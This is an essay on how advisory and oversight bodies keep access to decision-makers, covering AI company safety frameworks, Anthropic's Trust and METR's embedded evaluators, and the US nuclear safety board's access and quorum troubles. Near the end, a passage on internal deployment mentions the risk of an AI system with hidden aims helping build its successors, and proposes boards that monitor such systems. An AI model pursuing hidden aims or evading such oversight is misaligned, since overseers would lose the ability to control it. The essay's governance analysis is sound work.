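*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) grades the written promises of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. The governance criteria cover who makes decisions, who advises and challenges them, audits, board oversight, the company's attitude to risk, and transparency.

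Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best company on every criterion would have scored 54% overall and 75% on governance. The median governance score was 20%, making this the widest gap in the study. Stelling and colleagues suggest that governance may be easier to improve because companies can copy other industries, whereas some methods for analysing AI risks do not exist yet.

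Anthropic scored 75% on having an executive in charge of risk. Microsoft, Cohere and the Emirati company G42 each got 25% for mentioning a similar role without describing it in detail. The median score was zero. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development, and did not make clear who had the final decision or a veto.

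The scores measure written commitments, not conduct. A company could score well by appointing a risk officer whom nobody consults, and a company with a vague framework might be quite careful in practice. The study also checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. Grading involved some subjective judgement.

Some of the documents are also out of date. Anthropic has revised its policy five times since the study, and OpenAI described a new review process in November 2026. Anthropic's new text might score higher on transparency but lower on pausing, because the study's benchmark includes a commitment to pause when a company cannot achieve the necessary controls.

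California can now fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it is still unclear what counts as a violation. The law makes breaking a written promise more serious, but it also gives cautious lawyers a reason to write "may consider" instead of "will".

### Two approvals at Anthropic

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. Staff experts draft it, and colleagues look for weaknesses. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the report and the criticisms go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and release, then send their decision, the report and the criticisms to the board and the Trust. Sending the criticisms with the report would make it harder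 for anyone to reduce them to "broadly supportive, with comments", as the invented company's launch office did.

The officer approves relevant decisions on development and release, reviews major contracts, and makes sure the policy has enough resources. The approval power seems to let the officer stop development or a release, but the policy has no procedure for a disagreement between the officer and the chief executive. The officer also interprets the policy and receives complaints that the company has broken it, so they may have to judge a complaint about a decision they approved.

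The policy partly addresses this problem by letting staff complain, anonymously if they like, to an executive who does not report to the officer. If the complaint concerns the officer's own conduct, it must go to at least one director. An engineer who thought the officer had ignored a test result could therefore reach the board without going through the officer. The board also gets quarterly updates on complaints, including those the company could not substantiate.

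Anthropic must give the full Risk Report to at least 200 employees. Until July 2026, its policy was to give it to all staff with regular clearance, who now get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic made the change because some information that matters to the assessment is too sensitive to share so widely. Restricting the full report lowers the risk of leaks but leaves fewer people who might notice the equivalent of page 140.

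The board and the Trust normally learn of a decision after the two executives have made it. But both must approve the report if Anthropic's decision to go ahead gives a major role to the argument that a dangerous model adds little risk because competitors already offer similar ones. This is a form of mandatory referral for an argument that would tempt a company under pressure. However, someone has to judge whether the argument's role was "major", and the policy leaves questions of interpretation to the officer.

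### Dropping the promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 tied training and release to specific safeguards. If a model's abilities passed a threshold, the company had to have the required safeguards in place or act promptly to reduce the risk until it did. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, ended the commitment not to train or release models without adequate safeguards.

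Anthropic reasoned that the danger to society depends on every developer. If one company paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic therefore separated what it plans to do regardless of competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. An executive told TIME that it made little sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

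Anthropic still has some duty to delay. If it has built or will soon build a model that can dramatically speed up AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same, it must delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This duty ends when the company no longer believes it has a significant lead. Under a second commitment, if all the relevant competitors have strong safety measures, Anthropic must match those measures or delay.

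The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, gave Anthropic credit for announcing the change openly, but thought the company had broken promises that other people relied on. The research organisation GovAI was more favourable in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, arguing that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow. GovAI valued the new Risk Reports, although they still rely largely on what Anthropic reports about itself, and worried that competitors would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

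The change probably weakened the safety officer's position. Under the old policy, an officer who found the safeguards inadequate could cite a rule. Now the officer often has to argue that a model's risks outweigh its benefits, which a chief executive can more easily dispute. But the old rule protected the officer only as long as the board kept it, and the board dropped the rule before it had forced a pause of the kind Anthropic feared.

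Version 3.0 also introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals on which Anthropic grades itself. One goal was to build an internal method that was at least as good as its outside testers at finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company met this goal in October, almost three months early. A public deadline gives a safety team something to cite when it asks for staff, though Anthropic can change the goals.

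### What the Trust can do

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic, whose job is to keep the company to its public purpose. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that it is meant to have five trustees with expertise in subjects such as AI safety and national security. The Trust elects and can remove a majority of the directors, but it cannot dismiss the chief executive itself, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*

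In April 2026, version 3.2 of the scaling policy improved the Trust's access to information. Anthropic (2026) says that the Trust can now request an outside review of a Risk Report, must approve the reviewers, and receives regular briefings. The trustees can therefore get a second opinion without persuading management that they need one.

Suppose the trustees believe the two executives have approved a dangerous release. Unless a briefing has warned them, they learn of it after the decision. They ask for an outside review, for which the policy normally allows 30 days. If the review supports them and the executives still disagree, the trustees can replace directors until the board is willing to overrule or dismiss the chief executive. This is far more power than most advisory bodies have, but customers might have been using the model for a month or more before the Trust could exercise that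 power.

The Trust's power also has limits within the company. Anthropic's seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including elections for the directors the Trust does not choose. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi reads the company's prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust. If he is right, some of the people the Trust oversees could override it with enough support from colleagues. He also thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

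Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, its members are Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official. Narasimhan's experience of a heavily regulated industry may be useful, but neither man is known for work on AI. The scaling policy gives duties to the whole board and never mentions this committee, so it is unclear what power the committee has over a release.

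### METR moves in

In his essay of 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed to having outside evaluators work inside the company. The next month, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company equipment and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits.

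Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can publicly question without revealing the redacted content. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to METR's team as they would to colleagues working on the same risks. These terms are much closer to employee-level access than those in OpenAI's assessor agreements of the following month.

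METR is the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic is creating two lower tiers, and evaluators in the lowest need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August Risk Report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access afterwards. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture.

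Anthropic compared METR's role to that of the examiners whom regulators station permanently in large banks. But a bank does not choose its examiners, and their regulator can order changes. METR can investigate and publish, but the terms in these reports give it no right to be heard before a release or to receive a reply. Under the scaling policy, outside reviewers also receive a Risk Report only after the two executives have made their decision, and up to a week after the board and the Trust receive it. Anthropic says it will try to move towards finishing outside reviews before the board and the Trust consider a report, and may require this later.

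### Did METR change Anthropic's mind?

An earlier project offers some evidence of what METR's access can achieve. From 12 August to 29 October, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the company shared data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and let METR interview staff. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks nearly twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be between 1.3 and 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI use, also with a lot of uncertainty.

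Under this arrangement, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a much broader right than it has over the embedded team. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of Anthropic's safety work, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other developers go faster. The redactions limited what outsiders could learn, but Anthropic's executives already had the underlying data.

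The finding mattered because a doubling of the rate of progress is one of the thresholds in Anthropic's scaling policy. The threshold requires that the company observe or expect the doubling, and that automated research plausibly account for a substantial part of it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July had been low, but METR thought those models might already have crossed the threshold.

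METR published both documents on 5 November. Five days later, Anthropic said in an amendment to its share prospectus that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company as basing this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress".

The timing suggests that METR may have influenced the decision, but there are other explanations. Anthropic had already warned in an earlier version of the prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that the company was preparing its own analysis. A company about to sell shares also has strong legal reasons to tell investors about a change like this. METR may have influenced the timing of the announcement more than the decision itself.

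The wording could delay some of the consequences. Anthropic must get an outside review of a heavily redacted Risk Report if the report covers a model the company judges to have crossed the threshold. The day before the filing, Anthropic said its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem to have crossed it, "though this assessment is uncertain". Anthropic could therefore have met the threshold as a company without yet having a model that triggers the review.

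In a post on 30 November, Amodei announced two measures that would slow Anthropic down. The company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, much less than the 60 to 90 days he recommended in the same post. It has also put off the first stage of training its next model from November to January at the earliest. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, this delay freed staff to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems.

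The delay was a costly precaution, like OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, and it is just as hard to tell whose advice led to it. Amodei called the delay proactive and said no incident had prompted it. The report mentions METR's findings as background, but does not say whether the safety officer, the Trust or the board committee asked for the delay.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Microsoft did not sign. El Cronista describes a pledge of outside reviews, risk assessments and internal checks on what models can do and how they behave, with cyberattacks among the main concerns. The Associated Press reported that the Accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee.

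If these provisions were combined, internal controls would produce evidence, an auditor would check it, and a committee of directors would receive both the evidence and the auditor's findings. The board could then learn of a problem that management had overlooked or played down. How well this worked would depend partly on whether the auditor could speak to the directors without management present, and whether the committee could delay a release or only discuss it.

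A board committee would also have more power at some companies than at others. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes at Meta, so he could replace directors who blocked a product he wanted. Anthropic's founders would find that harder because of the Trust.

Outside review has made some progress, but little of it is due to the Accord. More than two weeks before the signing, Anthropic promised to bring in evaluators. Sam Altman's promise to give outside assessors access to OpenAI also came before the Accord. Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI had already taken part in an assessment of the dangers of AI agents inside their companies, which METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes. METR said it had more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence than in earlier projects. xAI did not take part in that assessment, so it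 may have to change more than the others to meet the Accord's terms.

In October, the Super Intelligence Force set up a working group on the Accord, but El Cronista found nothing in the early announcements that gave the Force a role in enforcing it. The agreement does not seem to be legally binding, and Trump has ruled out federal regulation of AI. A company that appointed a compliant auditor or a weak committee would mainly risk embarrassment and perhaps losing the goodwill of a government that is also a customer.

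## Which institutional designs preserve access?

Most safety bodies at AI companies depend on policies that the company wrote and can change. Governments have tried firmer arrangements, using some combination of nine mechanisms. The table compares these mechanisms across the five steps of access: obtaining information, setting the agenda, being heard before a decision, receiving a reply and leaving a record.

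| Device | Steps it secures | How a decision-maker can get around it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory existence | None directly, but the other devices need a body to attach to | Leave seats empty or consult someone else | The body may outlive its usefulness |
| Protected terms | None directly, but members can speak more freely | Wait for terms to end and appoint friendlier people | Bad appointments last |
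| Independent staff and money | Information | Cut the budget | Salaries and repeated analysis |
| Right to information | Information | Redact, delay or dispute the body's remit | Staff time and the risk of leaks |
| Mandatory referral | Agenda; hearing | Relabel the decision, or settle it informally first | Delay |
| Reporting line to the top | Agenda; hearing | Keep the meeting but decide elsewhere | The top person's time |
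| Duty to reply | Reply; record | Answer late or say nothing useful | Time spent on formal letters |
| Publication | Record | Classify the advice or take it offline | Less candour, exposed secrets |
| Stop authority | Hearing | Keep the body uninformed | Delay, and power without accountability |

No single device covers all five steps, so a council needs several, and a determined official will look for the one that is missing.

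### Keeping the body and changing what is in it

Officials can curb an advisory body without abolishing it. At Hanford, a heavily contaminated nuclear site in Washington State, an advisory board has brought together tribes, unions, environmental groups and local governments for more than 30 years, with each group nominating its own representatives. *'Highly disrespectful.' White House to pick who will advise feds on Hanford* (Cary, August 2026) reported that the Department of Energy had ended these nominations. The White House was expected to choose 20 members from 25 applicants, for a board that once had as many as 70 people, including alternates.

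The department said the change would bring continuity and efficiency and give more say to people who live near the site. A board of 70 may well have been unwieldy. But the new board will not advise the state and federal environmental regulators, who had received the old board's advice along with the department. They could have acted on any warning the department ignored.

Protected terms would have slowed such a purge. Schuett and colleagues suggest that a company should be able to remove a member of its AI ethics board only by a special majority and for a special reason, such as a breach of the code of conduct, and never because of a decision the member made. A company can still write these protections into a contract, but the US government has less room to provide them at public agencies. Before the Supreme Court's 2026 ruling on the Federal Trade Commission, an appeals court had held that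 Congress could not stop the president from removing members of the National Labor Relations Board without cause, according to Mondaq's *The NLRB In April 2026* (2026).

An advisory body's funding is easier to take away than its seat. The Pentagon has an office that independently reviews how new weapons perform in tests. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to shrink, and it lost about 74% of its staff and nearly 80% of its budget. The office has since removed its annual reports from the public web, although the law requires it to post them, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). Readers now need a Defense Department access card to see them.

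An official said foreign adversaries could use AI tools to assemble the reports into profiles of American weaknesses. This is a serious objection to publication, because details that are harmless separately can be harmful together. It would justify leaving out more details, but it is harder to see why it requires hiding reports that had been public for years and that adversaries have presumably already copied.

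### A nuclear board with almost every device

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) has most of the design features in the table, so its recent troubles are a good test of them. It oversees about 100 facilities at ten US Department of Energy sites, including places where workers handle plutonium and take warheads apart. Congress created it in 1988, after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl made people less willing to let the department police itself.

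GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025), a review by Congress's audit office, describes an agency of about 110 people, with inspectors permanently assigned to five of the sites. The president nominates and the Senate confirms its five leaders, all nuclear safety experts, and no more than three may belong to the same party. The board cannot fine the Energy Department or order it to stop work. No outside regulator can do so either, because the energy secretary acts "as operator and regulator" of the facilities. *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (Sosson, 2026) quotes this phrase from the statute.

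Congress therefore tried to make the board's advice hard to ignore. The board first sends the secretary a draft recommendation and allows 30 days for comments. It then publishes the final version in the Federal Register, and the U.S. Code gives the public another 30 days to comment. The secretary must answer in writing within 45 days of that notice, unless the board allows more time, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the statute, *Board recommendations*. The secretary may reject a recommendation, but the U.S. Code (2023) requires the secretary to publish the final decision with reasons and send both to six committees of Congress. The department must give the board an implementation plan within 90 days for anything the secretary accepts.

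The process is slower in practice. On 21 February 2020 the board issued a recommendation about the department's nuclear safety rules. The secretary's first response appeared in the Federal Register (2020) that June. The Department of Energy (2021) recorded the final decision and its reasoning in November 2021, almost 21 months after the recommendation. The duty to reply got the board an answer, but in July 2026 it was still waiting for some of the work in the implementation plan.

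A rejected recommendation can still be productive. In 2019, the board made a recommendation about the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, where a fire after an earthquake could expose nearby workers to tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. The department rejected it, but the board then required a yearly report and briefing on what the department was doing to make the site safer.

The board rarely makes formal recommendations. Its latest, in January 2024, concerned radioactive cargo at Los Alamos, where the safety analysis had left out accidents such as a vehicle going off a steep cliff. Much of the board's influence comes through letters. It sent 20 letters with technical reports in fiscal year 2024, and ten of the letters required the department to respond.

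### Who decides what the board needs to see?

In May 2018 the department issued an order that sharply limited the board's access to the department's contractors. Defense Daily's *Federal Safety Board Details Fears of Lost Access at Nuclear Weapons Sites* describes a hearing at which the deputy energy secretary tried but failed to reassure the board's members. GAO later found that the order wrongly let the department decide what the board needed.

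Congress responded in the defence act for the 2020 fiscal year, which lets the secretary refuse access only to a person who lacks a security clearance or does not need the information for their duties. The act also addressed the department's worry about drafts and internal discussions by forbidding the board to publish them. The board could then read a draft rule while there was still time to change it, and officials could write candidly without their early thoughts becoming public. In 2022 the two agencies signed a memorandum on matters including access to people, facilities and information.

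Congress separated access from publication. This is a good answer to the objection that advisers with full access make everyone less candid, because that objection applies to publication rather than access.

The arrangement worked for a while. DNFSB (2025) told Congress that the board had not been denied access in the first half of 2025. In a memo on 10 March 2026, however, two senior officials told the department's field managers not to give the board draft standards or other deliberative material. Managers were to refer any request they thought might fall outside the board's legal authority to headquarters and the lawyers instead of answering it. DNFSB (2026) reproduced the memo and stated the board's objections in a letter to the energy secretary, Chris Wright, on 29 April.

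An agency can keep full control of its operations while letting its adviser read about them. The department reasonably argues that the secretary, who will answer for any accident, should run the facilities, and that a visiting inspector could make a job more dangerous by telling workers to change a procedure halfway through. The memo points out that Congress excluded the safety of atomic weapons from the board's functions, but it omits the next sentence of the law, which gives the board access to any weapons information it needs for its other work. The board also seems to have the stronger legal argument, since Congress changed the law in response to much the same claims.

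The memo had an immediate effect. Workers at the Pantex Plant in Texas use electrical testers when they assemble and take apart nuclear explosives, and a stray current could be very dangerous. The board's staff wanted to review the testers and asked for 33 documents from three places. On 11 March the agency that runs the plant paused its help while it considered whether the review was within the board's authority. In July the board told Congress that it had been unable to do the review.

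That report, from DNFSB (2026), lists eight outright denials in six months and calls the problem the most significant in the board's history. Many of the refusals concerned routine information. Staff lost their place on a regular call about safety and operations and received the slides instead, which left out much of the discussion. They also stopped receiving weekly reports from one site and got redacted ones from another. Advisers rely on such material to find out what to ask about, though officials may have thought each loss trivial.

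Losing access to drafts was more serious, because if the board can examine only standards already in force, it can comment only after the decision. In August 2026 the department revised 46 of its operating directives and cancelled four more. That November, a letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) asked the department's inspector general whether anyone had consulted independent oversight bodies first. The board could not have made the department wait for its comments. The two devices it most clearly lacks are mandatory referral, which the reactor committee has for new reactors, and stop authority.

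### One member left

The board last had all five members in 2017. It needs three for a quorum, which it lacked from October 2023 to July 2024. It lost its quorum again in January 2025, when its chair, Joyce Connery, left (DNFSB OIG, 2025). The acting chair's term ended nine months later, leaving only Patricia Lee, whose term runs to October 2027 (Nuclear News, *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum*, 2025).

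Part of the problem came from the same 2020 law that strengthened the board's access. Members could previously stay on after their terms expired. By 2018 they were quarrelling so badly that outside reviewers blamed them for poor morale throughout the agency, so Congress limited extensions to cases where a member's departure would leave the board without a quorum. The board had no quorum to preserve in October 2025, so the acting chair had to leave. A five-year term also starts when the previous one ends, even if the seat is empty, so nearly two years of Lee's term had passed before she took her seat.

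After a year without a quorum, the board can no longer hold hearings or issue the formal recommendations that oblige the secretary to publish a decision with reasons. The president and the Senate could therefore suspend that duty, intentionally or not, by leaving seats empty, and neither had to give a reason.

The staff continued some of the other steps. Before he left, the acting chair delegated authority to senior officials, including authority to require reports from the department, according to Exchange Monitor. *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk* (Shetty, 2025) describes continuing work on the plutonium facility at Los Alamos. Independent staff therefore preserved part of the board's information and its record, but they couldn't replace its power to demand an answer.

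They also seem to have lost standing. Energy Department officials told GAO in 2025 that the state of the board did not affect their day-to-day dealings with it. By April 2026, some career officials were citing the lack of a quorum as a reason not to answer requests. The board replied that the duty to cooperate does not depend on a quorum.

As a last resort, the board also has a duty to tell Congress twice a year about refusals. Legislators changed the law after the 2018 order, but the outcome in 2026 has been less encouraging so far. *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026) reported on 23 November that the board still could not get everything it wanted from the Nevada site, four months after Lee wrote to Congress.

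Some changes would make the board less fragile. Members could stay until the Senate confirmed their successors, though this would also keep bad members in place. Congress could also let the remaining members issue a recommendation when vacancies are the only obstacle. Lee would then speak with the authority of a board meant to have five experts. That is a real drawback, but the secretary could still reject her advice. As a middle course, staff could keep using powers the board has already delegated. The National Labor Relations Board ruled in 2026 that its regional directors could do this if it lost its quorum again.

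### Replies on transport and climate

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, has a simpler right to an answer. The transportation secretary has 90 days to say whether the department will adopt a recommendation fully, partly or not at all, and to give a timetable or reasons. The NTSB then grades the response and decides when to close the recommendation, which is useful because the department cannot declare the matter settled on its own.

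The NTSB has usually reported that recipients adopt about four in five of its recommendations. Many of those recipients are airlines, manufacturers and state governments, which do not share the secretary's duty to reply, so the figure is weak evidence of what the duty achieves. An investigator who has just explained why a plane crashed also has public attention that a council lacks when it warns about an accident that hasn't happened.

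Under the Climate Change Act 2008, the British government must consider the Climate Change Committee's advice before it sets a carbon budget, a legal limit on emissions over five years. If it sets the budget at a different level from the one the committee advised, it must publish its reasons. It set the first six budgets at the advised levels.

The committee also reports to Parliament each summer on whether the country is on course, and the government must respond by 15 October. The committee has repeatedly found that ministers lacked adequate policies to meet the budgets they had accepted. A government can agree to a limit that takes effect years later at little immediate cost, but insulating houses and replacing boilers costs money now. An advisory council would therefore look much more influential if it counted only the targets accepted than if it counted the boilers replaced.

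A missed deadline often has no consequence. In 2025 undercover auditors tested security checkpoints at US airports and found serious weaknesses. Federal law and department policy gave the agencies 90 days to say whether they agreed and what they would do. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reports that nearly five months passed without an answer. One reason was that a key finding was classified so tightly that only 13 people could see it, not including the leaders of the agency that runs the checkpoints.

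The simplest remedies for unanswered recommendations would be to treat silence as acceptance or to halt the activity until someone answers. Either would give the advisory body a form of stop authority, and a busy official might respond by sending boilerplate just before the deadline. A milder rule would put any unanswered recommendation on the agenda of the official's superior. This would take up the superior's time but leave the decision with someone who is accountable for it.

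### Two proposals for AI companies

Schuett and colleagues treat most of these devices as choices a company must make when designing an ethics board. The board might advise the directors, review releases, check risk assessments or act as a contact point for whistleblowers. They think its advice would work better with a direct channel to the directors, ideally to a risk committee. Evidence from US banks in the 2008 crisis weakly supports this view.

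Another proposal is to appoint liaisons, members of the ethics board who attend research teams' meetings. A liaison could hear about a problem early without joining the team. But the more time liaisons spend with a team, the more they may come to share its assumptions.

Several of their procedural points look more important after the energy board's experience. If the quorum is too high, a board may be unable to adopt anything, which favours doing nothing. A board that can meet only when the company asks will be no use in an emergency. Axon's ethics board had two official meetings a year. Members could talk to the company in between, but a board needs more contact than that when releases are only weeks apart.

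To give an ethics board the authority to stop a release, Schuett and colleagues suggest a contract that makes its decisions binding unless the directors override them with at least as large a share of their own votes. Suppose the ethics board votes 6–3, a two-thirds majority, to delay a release. A company with seven directors would then need five of them to go ahead. Four would otherwise have been enough, so the ethics board's vote would raise the threshold by one director. The directors keep the final decision and remain responsible for it. This largely answers the worry that unelected advisers will gain power without accountability, but it also means that the directors can always override the ethics board if they are united.

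They expect few companies to accept even that. They also give a good reason to be cautious about duplicated review. If other teams know that an ethics board will check their risk assessments, they may do them less carefully, and the board may have time only for a quick look. Adding the second review would then reduce scrutiny overall. The company can reduce this danger by telling each group exactly what it is responsible for checking.

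In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) examine internal deployment, in which only the developer can use an AI system. A company may use its most advanced systems this way for months before selling them, or never sell them. The researchers mainly fear that a system with hidden aims could help build its successors, and that a company could gain great power without anyone outside noticing. A committee that reviews only public releases would act too late to prevent either.

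Under one proposal, an Internal Deployment Team and an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board would supervise a company's internal use of its systems and enforce the company's safety policies through technical monitoring and human review. Written rules would specify which employees may use a system and for what. Before using a system, the company would also share information about the system's abilities and safeguards with selected staff and government agencies.

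Splitting the work between a team and a board makes sense because the team can watch a system every day, while the board, which meets less often, can ask whether the team has become too relaxed. But the board would then get most of its information from the team. It would need the right to question individual engineers, order its own tests and see raw results, or the team could control what it learns.

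The two bodies would also work at very different speeds. The energy board's process allows at least 75 days between a draft recommendation and the deadline for a reply, whereas staff at OpenAI have 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. In an emergency, the team would have to act under rules that the overseeing board had already set.

### A new office arrives

Suppose a country has a nine-member council on the dangers of AI. By law, government departments must give it information. The technology minister must consult it before approving an AI system to run part of the electricity grid, and must reply to its advice within 30 days. The government then creates an Office for AI Coordination, which gathers the views of six departments and gives the minister one agreed recommendation. (All of this is invented.)

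The council's statute has not changed, but the council has lost a good deal of its access to decision-makers. The new office can withhold its drafts from the council because it is not a department. By the time it consults the council, six departments have already agreed on an answer. It might also call the first grid system a "pilot" to avoid needing approval. If the council objects, the office drafts the minister's reply to the objection.

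The protections have to appear in the new office's charter as well as the council's, because the office's staff will follow the instructions written for them, even if the council could argue that the result violates the spirit of its law. The energy department's March 2026 memo, for example, told field managers to follow it over any conflicting older orders on the safety board until someone updated those orders.

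| Rule in the office's charter | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| Send drafts to the council when they go to the departments | The council sees a plan only after everyone else has agreed to it |
| Refer every decision on a published list, including pilots, and any other the council asks for | The office avoids review by relabelling a decision |
| Attach the council's advice in full, with a summary the council has approved | Four pages of objections become "broadly supportive, with comments" |
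| Have the minister sign the reply and give reasons | The office rejects advice that the minister has never seen |
| Let the council's chair meet the minister without the office | A complaint about the office has to go through the office |
| Record when advice arrived and when it reached the minister | Nobody can tell later whether a warning was lost or overruled |

The referral rule is probably the most valuable, and also the easiest for a council to abuse. The charter could give the council 14 days for each review and let the office proceed if the council misses the deadline. It could also limit the council to, say, 12 requests a year beyond the published list, so the council would have to save them for what worried it most. If each request took half an hour of the minister's time, all 12 would take six hours a year.

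An emergency exception is necessary because a minister may have to shut down a faulty grid system within minutes. The office could act first, tell the council within a day and send it the full record within a week. Without these reporting requirements, officials would have a reason to call many things emergencies.

The charter should also let the council's remaining members receive drafts and require a reply when there are vacancies, so that a government cannot avoid these rules by failing to make appointments. Members would read the drafts in confidence and publish their final advice after the decision, without any details that would help an attacker. The minister could still quickly remove these protections by amending the charter. Parliament could make that harder by putting the rules on drafts, referral and replies into the council's own statute, worded to cover any office advising the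 minister, whatever it is called.
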